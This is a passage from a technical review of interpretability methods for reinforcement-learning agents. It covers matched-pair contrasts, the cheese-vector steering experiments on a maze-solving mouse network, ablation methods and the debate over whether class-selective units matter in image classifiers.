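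These differences in behaviour could produce the study's main correlation on their own. Every agent must take the long way when the shortcut is closed. An agent with $p = 0.1$ also takes the long way in about half of the open episodes, so its two maps come from fairly similar walks. An agent with $p = 0.8$ takes the shortcut almost every time it is open, so its walks differ much more between the two maps. Any unit that responds to heading or recent movement will therefore tend to score higher in the second agent, even if neither network responds to the colour pink. As all the agents approach 100% shortcut use, their walks become more like one another's, and their scores should converge.

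The scores may still measure more than behaviour, since agents can behave alike while their networks differ. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes foraging agents trained with an extra objective of predicting their own position. Removing this objective had little effect on how the agents moved, but it eliminated the structured spatial representations in their networks. Two agents that use the shortcut equally often could likewise differ in how strongly they represent the pink wall. The convergence in Liu and Borisyuk's data may therefore reflect what the task requires of a network. But a score that mostly measured the agents' walks would also converge, and the free-running episodes do not distinguish these explanations.

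### Separating colour from an open passage

Better control of the walks would not separate the effect of the pink wall from that of the closed shortcut. That takes a two-by-two version of the factorial design that Friston and colleagues recommended, with colour and passability as the factors. A closed shortcut without pink is easy to make, because the wall can be white. To show pink when the shortcut is open, the simulation could return the code for pink along any sight line that passes through the gap, without changing the distance.

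Liu and Borisyuk's agents experienced only two of the four possible mazes, the pink blocked one and the white open one. The difference in activity between them combines the effects of the colour, the barrier and any interaction between the two, so comparing two mazes is not enough to separate their contributions. This table illustrates the problem with three invented units.

| Maze | Responds to pink | Responds to a barrier | Responds only to a pink barrier |
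|---|---|---|---|
| Pink, blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White, blocked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pink, open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White, open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three units have a contrast of 1 between the top and bottom rows. Only the middle rows distinguish them, and Liu and Borisyuk did not run those mazes. The effects can also cancel, so a unit that rises by 0.5 for pink and falls by 0.5 for a barrier has no contrast in the original comparison, although it responds to both.

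The middle rows also have a drawback, because an agent that has only seen pink on a closed shortcut may react to the unfamiliar sight of pink on an open one. Training agents in all four mazes would make the combination familiar. But if colour and passability varied independently during training, pink would no longer predict whether the shortcut was open, and the agent would have little reason to learn it. It is better to test agents trained in the original maze and interpret their reactions to unfamiliar combinations with some caution.

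Colour and distance carry the same information here, and there is some evidence on what agents do with such inputs. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, trained agents to find an unmarked goal using camera images and a goal vector, which gives the distance and direction to the goal. Either input would have been enough, but agents that always had both during training came to rely on both, and succeeded only part of the time when given one alone. The maze agents could similarly have learned to use both colour and distance, in which case many units would respond to both.

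### Removing a cue without opening a door

The problem arises partly because the landmark in this maze blocks the agent's way, which a cue does not have to do. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng mapped each unit's activity across the arena while the agent received both images and a goal vector, then switched off one of the two inputs and mapped the activity again. The arena and the goal stayed the same, so no new route appeared.

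Without the landmark, some units that had been active mainly in one part of the arena remained so, while others became inactive or active throughout the arena. In a few units, the preferred location now depended on the agent's heading, a change that a map averaged over headings would blur.

The results also depended on whether the agents had trained with missing inputs. In agents that had always trained with both inputs, almost all the units that still had a preferred location after an input was removed had a different one. In agents that had trained with one input missing a third of the time, many units kept their preferred location, especially when the images were removed. This matters for the shortcut maze because $p$ controls how familiar the open gap is. An agent with $p = 0.1$ has encountered the open gap in only one episode in ten, so part of its contrast may be a response to an unusual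 input.

Switching off an entire input stream is much cruder than removing one wall. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) describes a closer match to removing a single landmark. Agents moved along a straight track and had to stop in a reward zone. A single on/off input signalled when the agent was in the zone, and this signal was missing on half the trials. The track and the available actions stayed the same. The trained agents collected more than 99% of the rewards with or without the signal, so behaviour differs far less between the two kinds of trial than it does in the shortcut maze.

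Hawes and Nolan looked for the patterns of activity across units that accounted for most of the variation in the recurrent layer. The two leading patterns tracked the agent's location in much the same way with and without the signal. They then held these two patterns at values corresponding to a chosen place on the track, whatever the agent's actual position. The signal made the agent stop only when the held values corresponded to a place near the reward zone. The signal's effect on behaviour therefore depended on the location represented by the network's activity. A single average contrast between episodes with and without the signal would conceal this kind of interaction.

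### Route information when the wall is absent

Liu and Borisyuk also asked whether the recurrent layer as a whole carries information about where the agent is going. They took the time steps when an agent was still below the corridor and sorted them by the path it went on to take in that episode. This gave a "pre-shortcut" set and a "pre-entrance" set, with many positions in common. They measured how far apart the two sets were using a version of the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up points from two sets so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are 64-number activation vectors from the two sets, the score is

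$$W = \frac{1}{N D}\,\min_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ is the largest distance between any two points in the recordings. Surplus points in the larger set stay unpaired.

This separation grew throughout training, without an early dip, and was larger in agents that used the shortcut more. Liu and Borisyuk then split the units at the landmark cutoff and calculated the separation for each group, using only episodes with the shortcut open. The landmark-sensitive units separated the two routes better than the other units did, even though the maze had no pink wall.

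They offer two explanations. Landmark-sensitive units may matter for planning in general, or the landmark score may find units that carry useful information of any kind, since some units in a trained network become uninformative. The confounding of landmark and behaviour suggests a third. A well-trained agent takes the long way in closed episodes and mostly takes the shortcut in open ones, so the landmark score largely compares the two routes. A unit that tracks the route, or just the heading that goes with it, will get a high landmark score whether or not it responds to the wall. The same unit will also separate the routes in open episodes, because its high score came from the difference in its activity between routes.

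The best agents also provide little data for the comparison. If an agent takes the shortcut in 90% of 50 open episodes, the pre-entrance set comes from only five episodes, and the agent probably took the long way in those because of where it started. The separation score also tends to increase with the number of units in the vectors, so a fair test would need equal numbers of sensitive and insensitive units.

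### Replaying one agent's actions

Liu and Borisyuk were aware that changes in behaviour could change activity. As an agent improves, its pre-shortcut set fills up with open episodes and its pre-entrance set with closed ones, so the two sets contain increasingly different views. This alone could increase the separation between them.

Agents with $p = 0.8$ had reached about 90% shortcut use after 2 million steps, but their separation kept increasing. The link between separation and skill held even in open episodes alone, where the pink wall cannot contribute.

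Their strongest control uses "prescribed trajectories". They took the recorded actions of one agent, which used the shortcut about 60% of the time, and made every other agent repeat them while they recorded its activations. The maze is deterministic, so agents that start at the same point and take the same actions have the same positions and views. Any difference in their activations must therefore come from the networks. Separation still increased with training, which is good evidence that the agents learned to respond more differently to the two routes.

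It is less clear whether this shows planning, because an agent carrying out someone else's actions is not choosing a route, and its own policy might have taken it the other way. The control shows that the network's activity differs between the sights and movements that lead to the shortcut and those that lead to the entrance. That difference could reflect a plan or a record of which way the agent has been facing.

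Liu and Borisyuk applied this control only to route separation in open episodes, and not to the landmark score, where it would help a great deal. Actions that take the long way could be replayed in both mazes, with identical positions and headings at every step. Actions that go through the shortcut would run the agent into the pink wall in the closed maze. Replaying the long-way actions in all four mazes of the two-by-two design would remove the differences in behaviour and also separate the effect of colour from that of passability.

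They also warn that fixed stimuli can weaken representations, and that some may go undetected. A network learns its representations while following its own policy, so they argue that researchers should study the two together. This concern is legitimate, particularly for a recurrent layer, whose activity depends on a history that the agent's own policy might never have produced. But a weaker result with fixed stimuli can also mean that behaviour inflated the result without them. In their data, the differences in separation between agents with different $p$ shrank or disappeared when they restricted the analysis to open episodes or prescribed the actions, and they accept that the agents' policies contributed to the earlier differences. Running both versions and reporting the difference between the results would be more informative than relying on either alone.

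Part of the landmark comparison needs no new recordings, because every closed episode has an open partner with the same starting position and heading. At the first time step the agent has not yet moved, so differences in behaviour cannot affect the comparison. If the network's memory also starts out the same, the two activations differ only because of what the agent can see. This comparison would miss responses that build up over time, and it works only for starting points from which the shortcut is in view. It also cannot separate the effects of colour from those of distance.

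Liu and Borisyuk propose, as future work, ablating the high-scoring units to test whether the agent's choices depend on them, but they do not appear to have published this test. Hawes and Nolan's results are a reason not to assume its outcome. They could shift where their agents stopped by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units when they chose units by their effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups when they chose units by how much they contributed to the leading patterns of activity.

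## Comparing two maze images that differ only in one object

A researcher can rule out differences in behaviour by not letting the agent move. In both images of a matched pair, the agent is on the same square and has taken no actions, so the object cannot have changed the agent's path or the direction it was facing.

Pairs of maze images that differ only in one object work best for a network without memory, because its activations depend only on the current image. A single pair then shows exactly how much the object changes each unit's activation in that maze, and the researcher needs statistical tests only to find out whether the change holds in other mazes. But almost any unit that takes input from the object's part of the image will change at least slightly, however little that matters to the network, so the researcher still has to find out which changes affect behaviour.

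### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied this comparison to a network that moves a simulated mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. It takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze and produces probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put.

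Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues the wrong goal outside its training conditions. They trained it on 100,000 generated mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

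The mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square, where the paths to the two separate. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The cheese therefore influences the mouse more in some places than in others, even though the image always shows the whole maze.

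Removing cheese gives a cleaner comparison than removing the pink wall in Liu and Borisyuk's maze, because it doesn't open a new route.

Mini and colleagues focused on one layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, or 32,768 units in total. The rest of the network computes everything from these units' activations.

### The cheese vector and the eleven channels

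Mini and colleagues used two procedures on this layer, and only one of them is a comparison with and without the cheese. They put the mouse on its starting square, recorded the whole layer with the cheese in the maze and again without it, and subtracted. If $m$ is the layout of the maze, $c$ the position of the cheese and $s_0$ the starting square, the result is

$$v(m,c) = \mathrm{Activ}(m,c,s_0) - \mathrm{Activ}(m,\varnothing,s_0)$$

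where $\varnothing$ means no cheese. This is a difference vector with 32,768 entries, one contrast per unit, and they call it the cheese vector. They did not use it to rank units. They added it to the layer's activations, or subtracted it from them, to see what the mouse would do.

The other procedure was to move the cheese around a maze and look at each channel's map of activations. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. Mini and colleagues judged by eye that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese.

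The two procedures were linked in practice. Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues had described the work in a March 2023 forum post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. According to the post, the cheese vector came first, and Grietzer found the first of the eleven channels, channel 55, while looking through the channels that the vector affected. The team chose the full set by looking at maps, so the eleven need not be the channels with the largest contrasts.

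Looking at a channel's activation map is a stricter test than checking whether its contrast follows the cheese around the maze. A convolutional channel applies the same filter everywhere, so if it responds to the cheese at all, its contrast will usually follow the cheese. A channel that responds to every patch of yellow, or to many other things besides cheese, would pass the contrast test. In the eleven channels, the cheese's location is visible in a single map, without subtraction, which is closer to evidence that they carry information about where the cheese is.

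Another observer judging by eye might draw the line elsewhere, or overlook channels that track the cheese in a less obvious way. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describe channels that could be overlooked like this in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has channels that store future moves as maps, where a high activation at a location means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. But one of the channels for downward pushes signals with negative activations, and the paper also lists channels whose activity is one square away from the location it concerns. A researcher looking for bright spots directly on the object could miss both kinds.

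The test would be more repeatable if the researcher placed the cheese at many positions and counted how often each channel's most extreme activation fell on the cheese or at a fixed offset from it. The researcher could then report a score for all 128 channels instead of a list of eleven.

### Replacing the channels' activations

If the eleven channels influence the mouse only by indicating where the cheese is, the rest of the maze should not change that influence. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the eleven channels into the network while it processed the first maze, and left the other 117 channels alone. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the replacement should not change the mouse's behavior. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved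 there.

In a test on 200 mazes, the activations of the cheese-sensitive channels were replaced with those from a second maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Both figures come from the same channels and the same kind of replacement, so the difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese's location as these channels represent it.

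The 40% figure could not realistically have reached 100%, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or so far away that the mouse would ignore cheese there anyway. In the examples illustrated by Mini and colleagues, the mouse went to the substituted location when that location was near the top-right corner, and often headed for the corner otherwise. The remaining channels may also still respond to the real cheese.

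If the eleven channels depended only on the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same position would have no effect. The 11% therefore implies that the channels also depend on something else, perhaps the walls, and that the network's choices are slightly sensitive to it. Mini and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Small differences in activation could be enough to produce the visible effects, because two actions compete at a decision square, and if their probabilities are nearly equal, even a tiny change can reverse their order.

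Their appendix contains a less favourable test, in which they averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and repeated the replacement with 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location made a difference for the cheese-tracking channels and almost none for the random ones. But the change was still 70% as large with the cheese in the same place as with the cheese in a random place. At decision squares, it was only 28% as large (11 to 40). Even when the cheese's location matched, replacing the eleven cheese-tracking channels disturbed the policy more than replacing random channels did.

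Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suspect they picked channels with an unusually large influence on the policy. In one example from the forum post, with the cheese in a different place, replacing channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.31%, whereas replacing channel 52, chosen at random, changed them by 0.06%. They also point out that an average can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones. This matters in a maze because most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide. The decision-square result is more relevant to whether the mouse seeks the cheese, but it would be more convincing with its own random-channel control.

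### Setting one activation by hand

Mini and colleagues also chose a location in the maze, found the corresponding position in channel 55's grid, and set the activation there to +5.5. The mouse often went towards the chosen location and ignored the real cheese, although they had changed only one of 32,768 activations.

To measure how well this works across a whole maze, they calculated a path probability for each square. If the shortest path from the start to the square has $t$ steps, and the policy gives probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the correct action at each step, then

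$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

This is the typical probability of a correct step, so paths of different lengths can be compared. They removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements so that it would not compete with the edit.

In 13 by 13 mazes, the mean path probability was 0.647 after editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 after editing all eleven channels, with one activation in each channel set to +1.0. The relative difference grows with path length because the step probabilities multiply. At a typical step probability of 0.647, the chance of walking a 20-step path without a wasted move is about 0.02%, compared with about 0.07% at 0.695. The chance of arriving is higher than these figures because most successful trips include some wasted moves.

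The edits worked best for places near the path from the start to the top-right corner and became less effective farther from it, though they raised the path probability on average at every distance. In the comments on the forum post, a member of the team guessed that the edit would succeed about half the time for the top-left corner of a large maze and about 14% of the time for the bottom-right. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seemed to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

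These edits are strong evidence that a signal in channel 55 can steer the mouse. They are weaker evidence about what the channel normally does, because the researchers tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze. The resampling test complements them because it uses only activations that the network produces itself. Neither test shows whether the channels hold something like a belief about where the cheese is or part of a motive for seeking it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later extended the approach to an agent that must choose between several objects.

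### What the eleven channels leave out

Placing real cheese at the target square drew the mouse there more reliably than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also seeks cheese through other mechanisms they did not find.

This is probably right, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. Real cheese changes a whole patch of each channel's map, by amounts that vary between channels, while the edit changes one activation per channel by the same amount. Some of the shortfall may arise because the edit is so crude. A matched pair of mazes would separate the two explanations. The researcher could record the activations with the cheese at the target square, copy only the eleven channels from that recording into the maze without cheese, and measure the path probability again. Copying all 128 channels would reproduce the effect of real cheese exactly, because the rest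 of the network receives no other input. Any shortfall with eleven channels would then come from leaving out the other 117.

There is already some evidence that the signal is spread widely. When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's attraction to the cheese weakened reliably but only slightly. Someone who ranked the channels by contrast, found channel 55 near the top and tested it alone could easily conclude that it hardly matters.

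### Subtracting the cheese vector

The cheese vector uses the whole layer, so it includes whatever the eleven channels leave out. Mini and colleagues calculated it once per maze, from the starting square, and then added a multiple of it to the layer's activations wherever the mouse happened to be:

$$\mathrm{Activ}'(m,c,s) = \mathrm{Activ}(m,c,s) + \alpha\, v(m,c)$$

Here $s$ is the mouse's current square. With $\alpha = -1$, the vector is subtracted.

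On the starting square itself, this is guaranteed to work. Subtracting the contrast from the activations with the cheese leaves exactly the activations without it, and the policy must behave as if there were no cheese. On any other square the result is less certain. Let $C(s)$ be the contrast that a matched pair would give with the mouse on square $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{Activ}'(m,c,s) = \mathrm{Activ}(m,\varnothing,s) + \big[C(s) - C(s_0)\big]$$

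The term in square brackets is the interaction between the cheese and the mouse's position. If it is zero, subtracting the vector has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. If it is large, the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector substantially reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. The mouse often behaved exactly as it did in the same maze with no cheese, although in a few mazes it clearly behaved differently. When the team instead added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries, the policy became partly incoherent, so the effect of the cheese vector was not just the result of disturbing the layer.

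*Maze-solving agents*, a follow-up post by Turner (2023), explains that the researchers chose this layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping one where the effect looked interesting. The result may therefore not be typical of other layers, though it does seem typical of other networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese confined to a top-right block of a different size. Turner judged from plots of the mouse's choices that subtraction worked in every network that ever made the mouse detour for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the 2 by 2 block.

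### Why adding the vector did nothing

Adding the vector had no effect on the probability of the mouse stepping towards the cheese. One might expect an increase if subtracting the vector makes the mouse less interested in the cheese.

Grietzer suggested in the forum post that the vector may change how strongly the layer signals cheese at one particular place, and that if the cheese is already there, the signal may be as strong as the later layers can use. Strengthening it further would then make no difference. As an invented example, suppose the cheese signal has strength $x$, and a later unit with activation $\max(0,\,1-x)$ pushes the mouse towards the corner. With the cheese present, $x$ is 1 and the unit's activation is zero. Subtracting the vector lowers $x$ to 0 and raises the activation to 1, so the mouse turns towards the corner. Adding the vector raises $x$ to 2, but the activation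 stays at zero.

This is an interpretation that nobody on the team claimed to have confirmed. Turner wrote in the follow-up that he did not know why adding the vector failed. He had also found a second vector with the opposite problem. He took a maze in which the mouse could not reach the extreme top-right corner, opened a path to it, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing.

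Grietzer's explanation can account for both failures. Adding the cheese vector strengthens a signal for cheese that is already there, and subtracting the top-right vector weakens a signal for a path that is already missing. The explanation also fits the edits to channel 55, which attracted the mouse in mazes without cheese, where the signal had room to rise. It is harder to reconcile with a result from the network trained with cheese in a 6 by 6 block, where adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze. Perhaps the signal there was further from its ceiling, but that is a guess unless someone measures the ceiling separately. Adding the cheese vector throughout a maze with no cheese would test the explanation more directly.

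Because of this asymmetry, testing in only one direction can mislead anyone who ranks units by contrast. If Mini and colleagues had only added the vector, they might have concluded that the network did not use it.

### Where the vector works

A cheese vector from one maze can work in another, but only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The vector from maze 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, where the cheese is in the same position, but had no effect in maze 3. Mini and colleagues estimate from such examples that the cheese has to be within about two tiles of its original position. The maze is 25 tiles wide and the channels' grids are 16 positions wide, so two tiles is a little more than one grid position.

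The failure in maze 3 is a better control than the random numbers because the vector had a realistic size and structure, and only the location was wrong. The success in maze 795 suggests that the walls have little effect on the contrast. Together, the two results suggest that the vector mostly consists of local changes around the cheese. The top-right vector often transferred between mazes more easily, probably because the corner is in the same part of the image in every maze of the same size. When Turner added that vector from a small maze to a larger one, the mouse went to the middle.

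A single matched pair gives limited evidence about an individual unit because the unit's contrast can depend on where the cheese is. For example, a unit near the left edge of channel 55's grid has a large contrast when the cheese is on the left and little or none when it is on the right. Averaging each unit's contrast over many cheese positions would therefore give every unit in the channel a small score. Taking the channel's largest difference within each pair before averaging over pairs avoids this dilution.

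The position of the mouse matters too, but more in some layers than in others. A September 2024 forum post on the same network, *Exploring shard like behavior*, placed the cheese in the bottom-left corner of an empty 15 by 15 maze and moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal. At each of 14 positions, the author compared activations with and without the cheese and calculated the typical size of the contrast in each layer:

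$$d_\ell(s) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Activ}_\ell(c,s) - \mathrm{Activ}_\ell(\varnothing,s) \rVert}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}$$

where $n_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$. In the earlier layers, including the one that Mini and colleagues used, the size of the contrast hardly depended on where the mouse was. In the later layers it was largest with the mouse next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four squares away. The cheese's effect on the mouse's choices was similarly local.

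This may explain why a vector calculated at the starting square works in the rest of the maze, since the interaction term stays small if the contrast barely changes as the mouse moves. A commenter on the 2023 forum post had similarly predicted that subtraction should work in any layer that is still mostly decoding the image. The measurement is not conclusive, because two contrasts of the same size can involve different units. The evidence is also correlational, according to the post, and an empty maze is very different from anything the network was trained on.

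If the pattern holds in ordinary mazes, the best place to put the mouse depends on the layer. In the middle of the network, one recording from the starting square is enough to find channels that respond to the cheese. In the later layers, the same recording would show only small contrasts when the cheese is far away, so the researcher could dismiss units that respond strongly once the mouse gets close.

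## Ablating the selected units in vision and navigation networks

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit by removing the unit's contribution and measuring how the output changes. A large contrast in activity is not enough to show this. Researchers have mostly ablated units in image classifiers, where removing units that respond strongly to one kind of object often affected the output less than expected. How far that result applies to landmarks depends on what the researchers put in place of the removed activation and which output they measured.

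### Zero, the average or a value from another input

Let $y$ be an output, such as the probability of turning left, and let $r_i$ be the value that replaces unit $i$'s activation $a_i$. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx (r_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

The last factor is the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as the activation changes.

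Suppose a unit's activation is 5.0 without the pink wall and 5.2 with it. Zero ablation while the wall is in view lowers the activation by 5.2, although only 0.2 of that is a response to the wall. Zero is a reasonable neutral value for a unit that is usually inactive, but not for this one. The later layers receive a value that never occurred in training, and that alone could disrupt the agent.

Mean ablation sets the unit's activation to its average over many inputs. If the wall is present in half of them, the average is 5.1 and the activation changes by only 0.1. The method assumes that the average is a value the unit normally takes, which is false for a unit that is always at either 0 or 10. Mean ablation also removes the variation in the unit's activity that comes from anything else, such as the agent's heading.

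Resampled ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input. If that input is a matched maze without the pink wall, the replacement is 5.0, a change of −0.2, which is the unit's contrast with the sign reversed. Resampling is therefore best suited to a question about a landmark, provided that the two inputs differ in nothing else that affects the unit. In the cheese maze, the second input had different walls, and the replacement changed some of the mouse's choices even when the cheese was in the same place in both inputs.

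The formula also shows why ranking units by contrast can fail to predict the effect of ablating them. With a matched replacement, the effect is roughly the contrast times the gradient, and the ranking leaves out the gradient.

### Redundancy, compensation and general damage

An ablation may change nothing because other units carry the same signal. Suppose two units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, both rise from 0 to 1 when the pink wall appears, and a later unit computes $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$. Removing either one leaves the later unit at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, warn that redundancy can make ablation misleading in this way. Ablating larger and larger groups, starting from the top of the ranking, partly solves this problem.

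A network can also compensate for a disturbance. The agents that Hawes and Nolan trained to stop in a reward zone track their position by adding up their speed. When the researchers changed the speed for a single time step, the network's position estimate went wrong but returned to the expected value one step later. The correction failed when they reduced the recurrent weights to their two strongest components. A network that corrects an error this quickly might also recover from an ablation that lasts only one step.

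The agent's behaviour can also compensate for the ablation. An agent that fails to recognise the pink wall may still reach the target by walking up to the wall, finding the way blocked and going round.

Sometimes the test doesn't require the ablated signal. Hawes and Nolan held individual patterns of activity at zero, and the third-largest pattern appeared to matter only when the agent moved at speeds it had not experienced in training. If they had tested only at the training speeds, they would have had little reason to think the network depended on it.

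A large drop is easier to get and can mean very little. When Hawes and Nolan multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, the agent's reward fell to 12.8%, but the network's activity also moved far outside its normal range, so the drop doesn't show what any particular signal does. The sixth pattern accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity, yet holding it at zero cut reward by 93% on trials without the reward-zone signal. Activity stayed within its normal range, which makes this much better evidence of a specific role.

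The usual control is to ablate several random sets of units, each with as many units as the selected set and from the same layer. But randomly chosen units may be nearly inactive, in which case removing them has little effect whether or not the landmark units have a special role. A stricter control uses units that match the selected ones in activity, or in how much their removal changes the input to the next layer. The size of that change is $\lVert W_{\text{out}}\,\Delta a \rVert$, where $\Delta a$ is the change in the activations and $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the outgoing weights.

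Neither control can show that the damage is specific to the landmark. To test this, the researcher needs a task that uses the same skills without the landmark, such as walking to the same corner of an arena with no dividing wall. Suppose ablation lowers success from 95% to 60% in the pink-wall maze and from 95% to 62% in the plain arena. Then only 2 of the 35 percentage points lost in the maze could be specific to the landmark.

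### Selective units in image classifiers

The modern argument about selective units began with a 2018 study by Ari Morcos and colleagues, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They set the activations of individual units in image classifiers to zero, then compared the resulting loss of accuracy with each unit's class selectivity. They measured selectivity with CCMAS, the index that Gale and colleagues criticised. It takes a unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, subtracts its average for all other categories, and divides the result by the sum of the two averages.

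*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that most units had little effect on accuracy when removed, and that a unit's selectivity barely predicted how much it mattered. Networks that had memorised their training images were also much more fragile than networks that generalised to new ones, so the effect of an ablation depends on the network as well as the unit.

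Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They measured the accuracy drop in whichever category lost the most when a unit was removed, rather than the drop in overall accuracy. By this measure selectivity did predict damage, though Barrett and colleagues put the correlation at only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a single category, while many others were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos add that the category with the largest loss was not always the one the unit was selective for, and that gains in other categories could leave overall accuracy unchanged.

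These results are compatible because an average over many categories can hide a large loss in one. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common categories, and removing a unit cuts accuracy on one of them from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points, and a gain of 0.04 points in each of the other categories would cancel the loss.

Looking for the worst-hit category has the same problem as looking for peaks in a channel. Even when the ablated unit is unimportant, the worst-hit of 1,000 categories will usually lose some accuracy, because almost any disturbance tips a few borderline photographs into the wrong category. The right baseline is the damage from ablating randomly chosen units.

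In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), David Bau and colleagues also measured each category separately, in a network that classifies scenes. They ranked units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a particular category, and found good evidence that a small group of top-ranked units can matter a lot for that category. This does not show that ranking units by their responses would have identified the same ones.

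### Deleting selective units improved the average

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, reported what looks like the strongest evidence against the importance of selective units. They deleted units one at a time from two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, and measured the change in loss, a measure of error that also reflects how confident the network is. They concentrated on two layers of 4,096 units each. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, deleting a typical unit raised the loss by 0.053%. Deleting one highly selective unit lowered it by 0.051%, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293%. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was −0.43 across fc6, but only −0.09 in the next layer, fc7.

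We would expect part of this pattern from the way they measured damage. The median selectivity in fc6 was 0.90, so the median unit's average response to its favourite category was 19 times its average response to everything else. Setting such a unit to zero hardly changes how the network processes most photographs. Removing a unit that is active for hundreds of categories can affect far more photographs, and therefore the total.

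Kanda and colleagues then took the 597 fc6 units that were more selective than the median and whose deletion had lowered the overall loss. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss for its preferred category and lowered it for the others. The lower loss for the others was nearly guaranteed, because they make up 999 of the 1,000 categories and the researchers had chosen units whose deletion lowered the overall loss. The higher loss for the preferred category is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. It suggests that the network uses each of these units for its preferred category.

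Kanda and colleagues tested only the five photographs in each category that the network handled best, and they used the same photographs to measure selectivity, which limits how precisely the effects can be known. When they deleted many units at once and varied the mix that remained, the network did best with both selective and less selective units. Leavitt and Morcos describe similarly mixed results from a study by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, in which removing single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but removing units cumulatively suggested that it was beneficial.

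The choice of measure matters just as much in the pink-wall maze. If an agent trained with $p = 0.8$ meets the wall in one episode out of five, and ablation adds 20 steps to each of those episodes, the average over all episodes rises by only 4 steps. Its success rate might not change. A better measure would be how often the agent heads for the blocked shortcut when it has to choose a route, counting only episodes with the wall.

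### Training a network without selective units

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need to develop selective units in the first place, so they added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the network's convolutional channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

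In ResNet18, a network trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22, while accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a second network, trained on CIFAR10 images, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 20 with only a 2% drop in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, eventually to about 25% in ResNet18.

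Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the network had just moved its selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. They searched for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity, and its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew. The network had therefore become less selective, which is a stronger result than ablation could have given.

This result shows that a network can learn to classify images well without highly selective channels. However, researchers studying a landmark usually want to know whether an existing network uses the selective channels it has. The result cannot show this, because a network trained with the penalty may have found another solution. For example, an agent with pink-wall units might depend on them even if it could have learned the maze without them.

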